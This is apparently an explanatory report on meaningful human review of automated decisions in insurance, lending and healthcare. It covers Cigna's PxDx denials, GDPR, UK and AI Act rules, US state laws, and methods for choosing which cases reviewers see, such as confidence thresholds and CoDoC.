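Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that no patient is refused care because the check happens after treatment. After a denial, the patient's doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also said the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. Whether PxDx is called an algorithm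 makes little difference to oversight, because even simple software can largely determine a decision.

The doctors formally had **causal power**, since a denial needed their signature. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says they could approve a denial if they agreed with it after reviewing the claim. But if they really signed 50 denials in ten seconds, they had no time to use their power to refuse. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can remove causal power as well as knowledge.

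**Epistemic access.** Cigna's reviews fail this condition on either side's account. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna says in the scheduling report that they reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared the codes under that policy. A doctor could confirm that the codes didn't match, but would rarely learn that someone had entered the wrong code or that the patient's symptoms justified the test. Even if the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, as Cigna says, more time with the same information would not have solved this problem.

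Nothing in the reporting suggests that the doctors lacked self-control, meaning the ability to make a decision and act on it. The pace might have worn them down, but that is speculation.

**Fitting intentions.** The evidence on reviewers' intentions is indirect. ProPublica reports that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. But a doctor judged on speed has a reason not to look closely at cases, even if they don't want to deny anyone wrongly.

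PxDx also seems to fail on tracking, at least for patients who have a good reason for a test but the wrong code. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An independent doctor read the records and reversed the decision seven months after the test. One case chosen by journalists doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that giving a reviewer the records is not always enough.

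Cigna's best reply on tracking is that its list reflects medical evidence and includes more than 200 diagnosis codes that justify a vitamin D test, and that it pays a claim once the code is corrected. The system can therefore respond to a patient's reasons, but only if someone enters them as a code or appeals. Cigna estimated internally that 5% of people would appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unappealed.

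PxDx does fairly well on tracing, because Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led its development, could explain how it worked and why. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, a company presentation estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year, save $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The designers and managers could answer for the policy, but van Terheyden's letter carried the name of a doctor who had signed about 60,000 denials in a month.

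The strongest defence of the process is that the stakes are low. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills unexamined. A disputed $350 bill needs less oversight than a refusal to fund surgery, and the four conditions allow for that. This is a reasonable case for automatic denials that are easy to correct, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a doctor has judged their claim.

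### The case in court

Patients insured by Cigna sued in July 2023 in a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the plaintiffs' own complaint described doctors using PxDx.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that, under a plan with this wording, an algorithm may not make the decision even if "a medical director pushes the button". In the causal terms introduced earlier, the director was in the loop, but that did not satisfy the plan.

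In this ruling, the court was interpreting a contract, not defining meaningful review in general, and at that stage it had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna showed, without contradiction, that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx.

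The dispute over what the doctors looked at, and for how long, is still unresolved. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

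### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Cigna relied on its doctors' signatures to defend the process. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that human oversight often similarly makes a questionable system look acceptable without making it safer.

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposed laws and other policy documents that prescribe human oversight of software in government. He argues that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as catching the software's mistakes, yet the policies permit agencies to use software on the condition that a person oversees it. Agencies can then adopt flawed tools with a false sense of security, and they and their suppliers can blame any harm on the junior employee who was supposed to prevent it.

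Human review can lower accuracy even when the reviewer is competent. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where software is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 100 errors. Suppose a doctor corrects 40 of these but also replaces 45 of the 900 correct answers with wrong ones. That leaves 895 correct answers, five fewer than the software gave alone. In this example, review improves accuracy only if the share of errors the doctor corrects is more than nine times the share of correct answers the doctor makes wrong.

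In-Mind also supports Green's second step. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and warns that this can happen even if the human improves nothing. Patients may assume the doctor can explain or change the result when the doctor can do neither.

Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed. They cite cases in which people caught automated errors, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has specified what would make it effective. This weakens the first step of Green's argument if he means that people can never oversee automated decisions effectively, but it doesn't weaken his more practical complaint that policymakers assume without checking that people can.

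Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than letting government software decide alone or banning it. In the first stage, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the software. If the software violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer does not make it acceptable. The agency must also show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works and that the software improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification. It may not use the software until the public has had a chance to review that justification and the proposal has won democratic approval.

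The first stage would transfer easily to a hospital or bank. The second would be harder to transfer because private firms have no electorate. A regulator could take the public's place for insurers and lenders, though it would need the staff to examine the evidence and the power to refuse.

### Laux's design for fallible overseers

Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but draws a different design lesson. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he argues that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that institutions should anticipate both. Democracies already do this with officials by limiting their powers and terms, making them give reasons and letting courts review their decisions, without first proving that any particular official is dishonest.

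Laux turns this practice into principles for overseeing AI, including justification, limited mandates, collective decisions, accountability and transparency. An insurer that applied them to a process like PxDx might require a written reason for each denial, have a second doctor recheck a random sample, and publish how often independent reviewers reverse its decisions. These measures would make it more likely that someone would notice if a doctor signed denials without reviewing them.

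Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they use the software, while Laux focuses on limiting the damage when an overseer fails. A cautious organisation would want both, because even a good trial cannot predict how reviewers will behave after two years in the job. However, Laux's principles come from democratic theory, not from trials of AI oversight. The people who check the reviewers are also fallible, and each extra check costs money, which for a $350 bill may be more than the bill itself.

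### How far the criticism applies to experts

Green's main examples of officials who work with software are judges, police officers, teachers and social workers. Radiologists and experienced fraud investigators are in some respects better placed to oversee it. Sterz and colleagues note that doctors with substantial expertise in a disease may be better at recognising when software has misdiagnosed it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when software fails from the harder tasks of detecting its errors and working with it to achieve better results than either the person or the software could alone. Green's doubts apply less to taking over, because a skilled nurse can care for a patient during a computer failure even if the nurse is no more accurate than the computer on an ordinary day.

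Expertise mainly helps with epistemic access, though, and only if the expert has something to examine. The radiologist has the scan and the patient's history. Cigna's medical directors were also qualified doctors, but they had little chance to use their training on a diagnosis code. Expertise also doesn't protect against bad incentives or an impossible workload. Where software outperforms the expert, the calculation for the 1,000 cases still applies.

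Green's argument about legitimacy probably applies even more strongly to experts, since a doctor's signature reassures patients more than a clerk's does. His demand for evidence applies to them as well, and the evidence has to come from conditions like those of the job. An insurer can learn very little about doctors who have ten seconds and a code from a trial in which specialists caught errors with ten minutes and the full medical record.

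## What the law requires of human review

Green wants organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors before relying on those reviewers. Most laws require less, typically a qualified person with the power to change a decision, and some also require a record of what that person did. The duties vary widely by place and sector. An EU lender whose software refuses loans must usually offer applicants a human review. An American lender must give applicants reasons for a refusal but doesn't need a human reviewer. A Californian health insurer must have a clinician make each medical denial.

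### The EU's rule on decisions by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software alone makes about a person, if they have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for health data, which can be used only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest. A health insurer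 therefore can't rely on its contract with a patient to let software refuse a treatment on the basis of a diagnosis.

A lender can comply in two ways. It can have a loan officer decide every application, with the score as one input, so that Article 22 does not apply. Or, if one of the exceptions applies, it can let the software decide and have an officer reconsider the refusals that applicants contest. The second way is far cheaper if few applicants contest. A lender might therefore be tempted to automate its decisions, have an officer click through them, and claim that a person made each one.

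The EU's data protection authorities rejected that approach in guidelines they adopted in 2017. They said human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, a practice a former Cigna doctor described, would be unlikely to meet this standard. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has asked for a review.

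### When a score counts as the decision

The guidelines did not settle what happens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in the SCHUFA case on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions.

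The Court held that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Otherwise applicants would lack legal protection, because the bureau could say that it had not refused anyone, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, and lenders can measure how often this happens in their own decisions. Approving some low-scoring applicants for good reasons is evidence that officers are making the decisions. If officers never do so, a bureau and a lender will struggle to argue that the score was only one input, though a very accurate score could also produce few overrides.

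Regulators applied the judgment in 2025. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes an Austrian case in which a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The company confirmed the contract, then rejected it within about a minute because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection.

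In September 2025 the authority prohibited the credit bureau KSV1870 from calculating scores about this person for use in automated decisions, unless the person consented. The bureau had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no consent. But the authority accepted that the automated check by the energy supplier that rejected the customer was lawful, because it was necessary for entering into a contract. It reprimanded the supplier only for explaining too little. A credit bureau can't by itself remove the risk that its scoring is unlawful, because that risk depends on how much discretion its clients give their staff.

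Later that month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications without human intervention, and the company sent boilerplate replies when applicants asked why. The fine was for these poor explanations, so a lawful basis for automated decisions would not have protected the company.

The Court of Justice set the standard for explanations on 27 February 2025, in a case about a person who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. An organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers them a trade secret, it has to put that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. The reviewer needs this information too, because an officer who can't find out why the software refused an applicant can neither explain the refusal nor judge an objection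 to it.

### The Uber fine

The largest of these penalties came from outside finance. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

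Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the deputy chair of the authority that fined Uber as saying that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human". Banks do something similar when their fraud software freezes a customer's account before anyone investigates. They may have a better defence than Uber, because the GDPR allows EU or national law to authorise automated fraud monitoring. A bank that relies on this needs to identify the authorising law and the safeguards that come with it.

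### Regulators' advice on meaningful review

A year before the Uber fine, the Dutch authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes it as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but a company the authority is investigating would benefit from having answers to the questions in it.

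The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further in one respect. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a presumption of automation, under which an organisation should treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its suggestions. One of the paper's examples is a risk tool at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, where officers had the final say on suspects but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Another is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

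In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into a self-assessment, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It wrote the checklist for EU institutions and says it is not a formal test of compliance, but a bank or hospital could use most of it. Some of the controls are specific enough to design from:

- The job description states that the reviewer may override the system.
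- Reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a systematic fault, without fear of reprisal.
- Each reviewer has a maximum caseload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
- At least two people independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as a withdrawal of funds.
- The organisation records and analyses every override.
- Auditors check a fixed share of the logs, for example 10%, including favourable outcomes as well as unfavourable ones.

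The EDPS also warns that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. If an organisation reports thousands of successful overrides, its model may be bad. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the software handled and whether the overrides were correct.

### The pending changes to Article 22

The EU may soon amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let companies claim that an automated decision is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would benefit lenders, who find it hard to argue under the current text that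 a loan decision must be automated, because a loan officer could always make it.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were more cautious. Their first draft appeared to drop the redesign altogether, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the existing wording that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions, but in the explanatory text the Council seems to accept the Commission's point about contracts.

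The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the changes as planned. Designers should build for the current Article 22 and treat the contract exception as the part most likely to change.

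### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its rules on automated decisions now differ from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the regulator's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

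A British lender may now let software alone refuse loans without showing that a contract, a law or the applicant's consent allows it. The lender must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Fully automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, such as an insurer's, still require the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authorisation combined with a recognised substantial public interest.

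These rules apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that is now in the legislation itself. In March 2026 the regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on what it means. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should meet five criteria:

- They assess the decision at a point where they can actually affect the outcome.
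- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO's list corresponds closely to two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, causal power and epistemic access, but leaves out self-control and fitting intentions. An exhausted officer whose bonus depends on speed could meet all five ICO criteria on paper. The EDPS checklist is more useful here because it includes limits on workload.

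The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. The people who designed the software don't count as reviewers, because they did their work before the case arose. A clerk who only types in the data doesn't count either. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome, so the decision is solely automated. The bank may still make it, but has to provide the safeguards.

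The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision, and the ICO rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute. If a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a day and officers carefully review a random 50 before the letters go out, the other 950 decisions remain solely automated, and those applicants are entitled to the safeguards. The EDPS's 10% sample is compatible with this because it is an audit of the logs, which can reveal a fault in the system, while the ICO's criteria concern whether a person took part in a particular decision.

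The same reasoning applies to approvals, which many organisations leave to software alone. The ICO's examples of legal effects include "approving or refusing" access to a public service, so a favourable decision can also be significant. A customer given a loan they can't afford could have reason to complain about the automated approval.

The ICO adds that organisations should record how the reviewer was involved, but it doesn't prescribe a format. A timestamp and a name would show that someone opened the file, but a sentence about what the reviewer considered would be much better evidence of a real assessment.

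Articles 22A to 22D already bind organisations, but the five criteria are still a draft and only the regulator's provisional interpretation of those articles. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that it was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code, including on how firms log what agents do.

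### The EU AI Act

The GDPR and its UK counterpart regulate individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act covers the systems that produce them and divides oversight between two parties.

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the risk, the overseer must be able to:

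- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so. A bank can meet some of these duties by following the governance rules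 that financial supervisors already impose.

Hospital staff can override software only if the supplier has built in a way to do so and the hospital allows them to use it. If the software has no override, the hospital can't make up for that by training its staff. The division of duties at least makes clear whether the supplier or the hospital has to act.

For most systems, neither article requires anyone to review every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could satisfy the AI Act by having someone monitor the whole system with the power to stop it, but its loan refusals might still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The lender therefore has to check its design against both laws.

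The Act covers only some of the decisions that hospitals, insurers and banks automate. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. It excludes software that detects financial fraud and doesn't mention trading programs. A private insurer's software for denying claims doesn't obviously fall under the insurance entry, although a system that decides on publicly funded healthcare may fall under the entry for public benefits. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale.

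The duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* covers the May 2026 agreement on the new dates, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. This could discourage a lender from fixing an old credit model that is drifting, because leaving it alone could put off compliance for years.

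### American laws on medical denials

American states regulate the denial of care more directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that determination, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

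That last requirement makes the law stricter than one that only requires a signature. California's rules cover these reviews even when they take place after treatment, so a process like Cigna's PxDx would seem to need more than a comparison of codes to deny a claim as medically unnecessary. The law still allows software to approve requests alone.

Several other states had similar laws in force during 2026, but their wording differs in important ways. In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for a denial on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer could try to satisfy that by having a doctor glance at the result. Texas is stricter, because automated systems there may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", although insurers may use them for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review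 each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland requires insurers' tools to take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and does not let the tools deny care. A national insurer would find it simplest to design for the strictest of these laws.

Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to such plans. Federal rules require these plans to consult a suitable health professional about a denial that involved medical judgement, but only when someone appeals. In Medicare Advantage, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review any proposed denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The Doctors Not AI bill is still before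 Congress and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

### Software that advises clinicians

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that fails this condition can still reach the market as a regulated device.

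Under FDA guidance revised in January 2026, developers should give clinicians a plain description of the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. The software should also identify any relevant information that is missing for the patient in question. The agency has become more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

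The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a mammography tool counts as a device however clearly its output is explained. The FDA also considers that clinicians can't properly review advice on time-critical decisions, which would include many sepsis alerts. This seems sensible, since a clear explanation is of little use to a doctor with no time to read it. But the exemption depends on what the developer intends and supplies. A hospital that buys exempt software can't assume that its doctors review the basis for the recommendations, because the FDA doesn't check whether they do.

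### American credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The lender must keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after the notice. None of these rules requires a person to review the application.

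Requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal lets applicants spot errors. Someone who learns that they were refused because of a debt they never had can dispute it with the credit bureau. But the applicant has to find the error and dispute it, and accurate reasons don't help a person whose circumstances the model wasn't designed to account for.

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will place new duties on businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about lending and healthcare, as Rijo notes in the article on automated decision-making. These duties do not apply if a person can interpret the output, reviews it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules will have little effect on many banks and hospitals, because the underlying privacy law exempts most data that federal financial and medical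 privacy laws already cover.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who must review | Which cases | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force and unamended | A person with the authority and competence to change the decision | Contested decisions, where the software decided under a contract or by consent; every case, if the organisation wants to stay outside Article 22 | On request after the decision; before it takes effect, to stay outside | No specific form, but the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
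| UK Articles 22A to 22D, in force; guidance still a draft | A trained person with discretion to alter the decision | Significant decisions that people challenge; every case, to stay outside the rules | On request after the decision; before it takes effect, to stay outside | How the person was involved (draft guidance) |
| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | High-risk systems as a whole, with no general duty to review each case | While the system is in use | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
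| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Every denial, delay or change of care based on medical necessity | Before the insurer issues the decision | Written clinical reasons and the name of the professional responsible |
| Medicare Advantage rules, in force | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Every proposed denial based on medical necessity | Before the insurer issues the decision | Written denial notice with reasons |
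| FDA guidance on advisory software, revised January 2026 | A clinician who can check the basis of the advice | Recommendations from software that claims the exemption | Before acting on the advice | Developer's description of the logic, data and validation |
| US credit law, in force | Nobody | None | Reasons normally due within 30 days of a complete application | Application records, for 25 months |

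## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Where the law doesn't dictate which cases a person must review, having people review every case is often a mistake. Review costs money, and reviewers sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile if the errors it removes matter more than the errors it adds and the time it takes:

p × c × L₁ − (1 − p) × s × L₂ > k

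The machine is wrong with probability p. When it is wrong, the reviewer catches the error with probability c, which avoids a loss of L₁. When it is right, the reviewer wrongly overrides it with probability s, which causes a loss of L₂. Each review costs k.

Suppose a lender's reviewers catch 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly reverse 2% of its correct decisions. Every wrong decision costs $2,000, and each review costs $15.

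| Machine's error rate | Gain from caught errors | Loss from spoiled decisions | Result before cost | Result after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60.00 | $38.00 | +$22.00 | +$7.00 |
| 3% | $36.00 | $38.80 | −$2.80 | −$17.80 |

At a 3% error rate, the lender would lose money on these reviews even if the reviewers worked for nothing. The break-even error rate is about 4.4%, but it would rise to 8.6% if tired reviewers caught only 30% of errors. The lender therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are to choose cases sensibly.

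The decision to review a case should depend on the error rate for that kind of case. For example, software might make 1,000 loan decisions and get 30 wrong, with 21 of the errors among 100 applicants with unusual incomes. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would lose the lender $17,800, while reviewing only those 100 would gain it about $20,500.

Missing an error and reviewing a correct decision rarely cause equal losses. Failing to notice a deteriorating patient does far more harm than examining a stable one, so a hospital may want a nurse to check cases even where the software is wrong much less than 1% of the time. The choice of cases also depends on whose losses are counted. A health insurer that considers only its own money loses nothing when it wrongly denies a claim, so on that basis its doctors should review only approvals.

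### How many alerts a fraud team can handle

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones, and lets the rest through. Investigators receive 10,890 alerts a day, only 8.3% of which are fraud. At five minutes per alert, the reviews take about 908 hours a day, enough to occupy 130 investigators for seven hours each. The table compares this with a higher threshold that, in this made-up example, flags 75% of fraudulent payments and 0.3% of honest ones.

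| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 750 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 250 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,990 | 2,997 |
| Total alerts | 10,890 | 3,747 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Reviewer-hours | 908 | 312 |

The higher threshold saves about 595 hours a day, roughly two thirds of the work, and misses 150 more frauds.

The average of 8.3% is misleading here because raising the threshold removes the least suspicious alerts, and only 2.1% of the 7,143 alerts removed are fraud. With the lender's figures, reviewing them would lose about $14 per alert, even before counting the cost of the review, because investigators would block too many honest payments. But blocking an honest payment probably costs the customer and the bank much less than $2,000. If it costs them $100, each review gains about $23, more than the $15 the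 review costs, and the bank should keep the lower threshold if it can find the staff.

Salgado-Criado (2025) notes in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that anti-money-laundering teams struggle with the number of alerts, and that automating the handling of low-priority alerts can leave more time for critical cases. This helps only if the software identifies low-priority alerts accurately.

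### Selecting cases by the model's confidence

The simplest way to choose cases is selective prediction. The software decides a case if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers to a person.

Confidence is calibrated if decisions that the software makes with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If they are right only 85% of the time, a lender that automates every decision above 95% confidence expects at most 5 errors in 100 but could get 15. The lender can measure the true error rates and raise the threshold, but this helps only if more confident decisions are still right more often.

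*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available AI models that can interpret images and answer in words. Each model judged whether each of 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. About 1,200 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers.

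On the glioma patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any of the eight models, even though the researchers could use the correct answers to find the best threshold. When they allowed 10% errors, the best model, Gemma-4-12B, could handle 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could handle more than 2.5%. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there. Recalibration would change the confidence scores but not the ranking of the slices, so the software would still accept the same errors.

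A threshold can also look safe because of who it was tested on. The model InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the healthy volunteers without deferring any cases to a reviewer, because it rarely reported a tumour, but it missed more than half of the abnormal slices from the glioma patients. A hospital that tested it mainly on healthy people could easily conclude that it needed no reviewer.

None of these models was built to read brain scans, and a radiologist would look at a whole scan instead of one slice. Purpose-built diagnostic software often produces a more informative score. But many people now use chat-style models that include a confidence level in their written answers, and a hospital should test that confidence level on its own patients before using it to select cases.

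### Learning to defer

In selective prediction, the choice of cases for review depends only on whether the machine is likely to be wrong, while in learning to defer it also depends on whether the reviewer is likely to do better.

Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right about each of two mammograms. A radiologist would be right 95% of the time on images like the first, but 60% of the time on images like the second. Selective prediction treats the two the same. A system that has learned which images the radiologist reads well sends the first to the radiologist and leaves the second to the software.

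Many methods train the diagnostic model together with the deferral rule, which decides which cases go to a person. Hospitals usually can't do this because manufacturers and regulators don't let them alter a diagnostic product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system called CoDoC that avoids this problem by leaving the diagnostic software unchanged.

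CoDoC learns from the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases. It estimates whether the software or the clinicians do better at each score, given how much the hospital cares about missed disease compared with false alarms. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases don't distort them. When a new image arrives, CoDoC looks up the image's score and either accepts the software's answer or sends the image to a clinician, who reads it without AI.

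CoDoC uses only the score, so it could not distinguish between the two mammograms in the example. It models how well clinicians do on average at each score. Learning to defer can in principle achieve more than this, but CoDoC needs far less data.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past screening records from 25,856 British women. In Britain two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC was used to select which mammograms went through this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity stayed about the same. The number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

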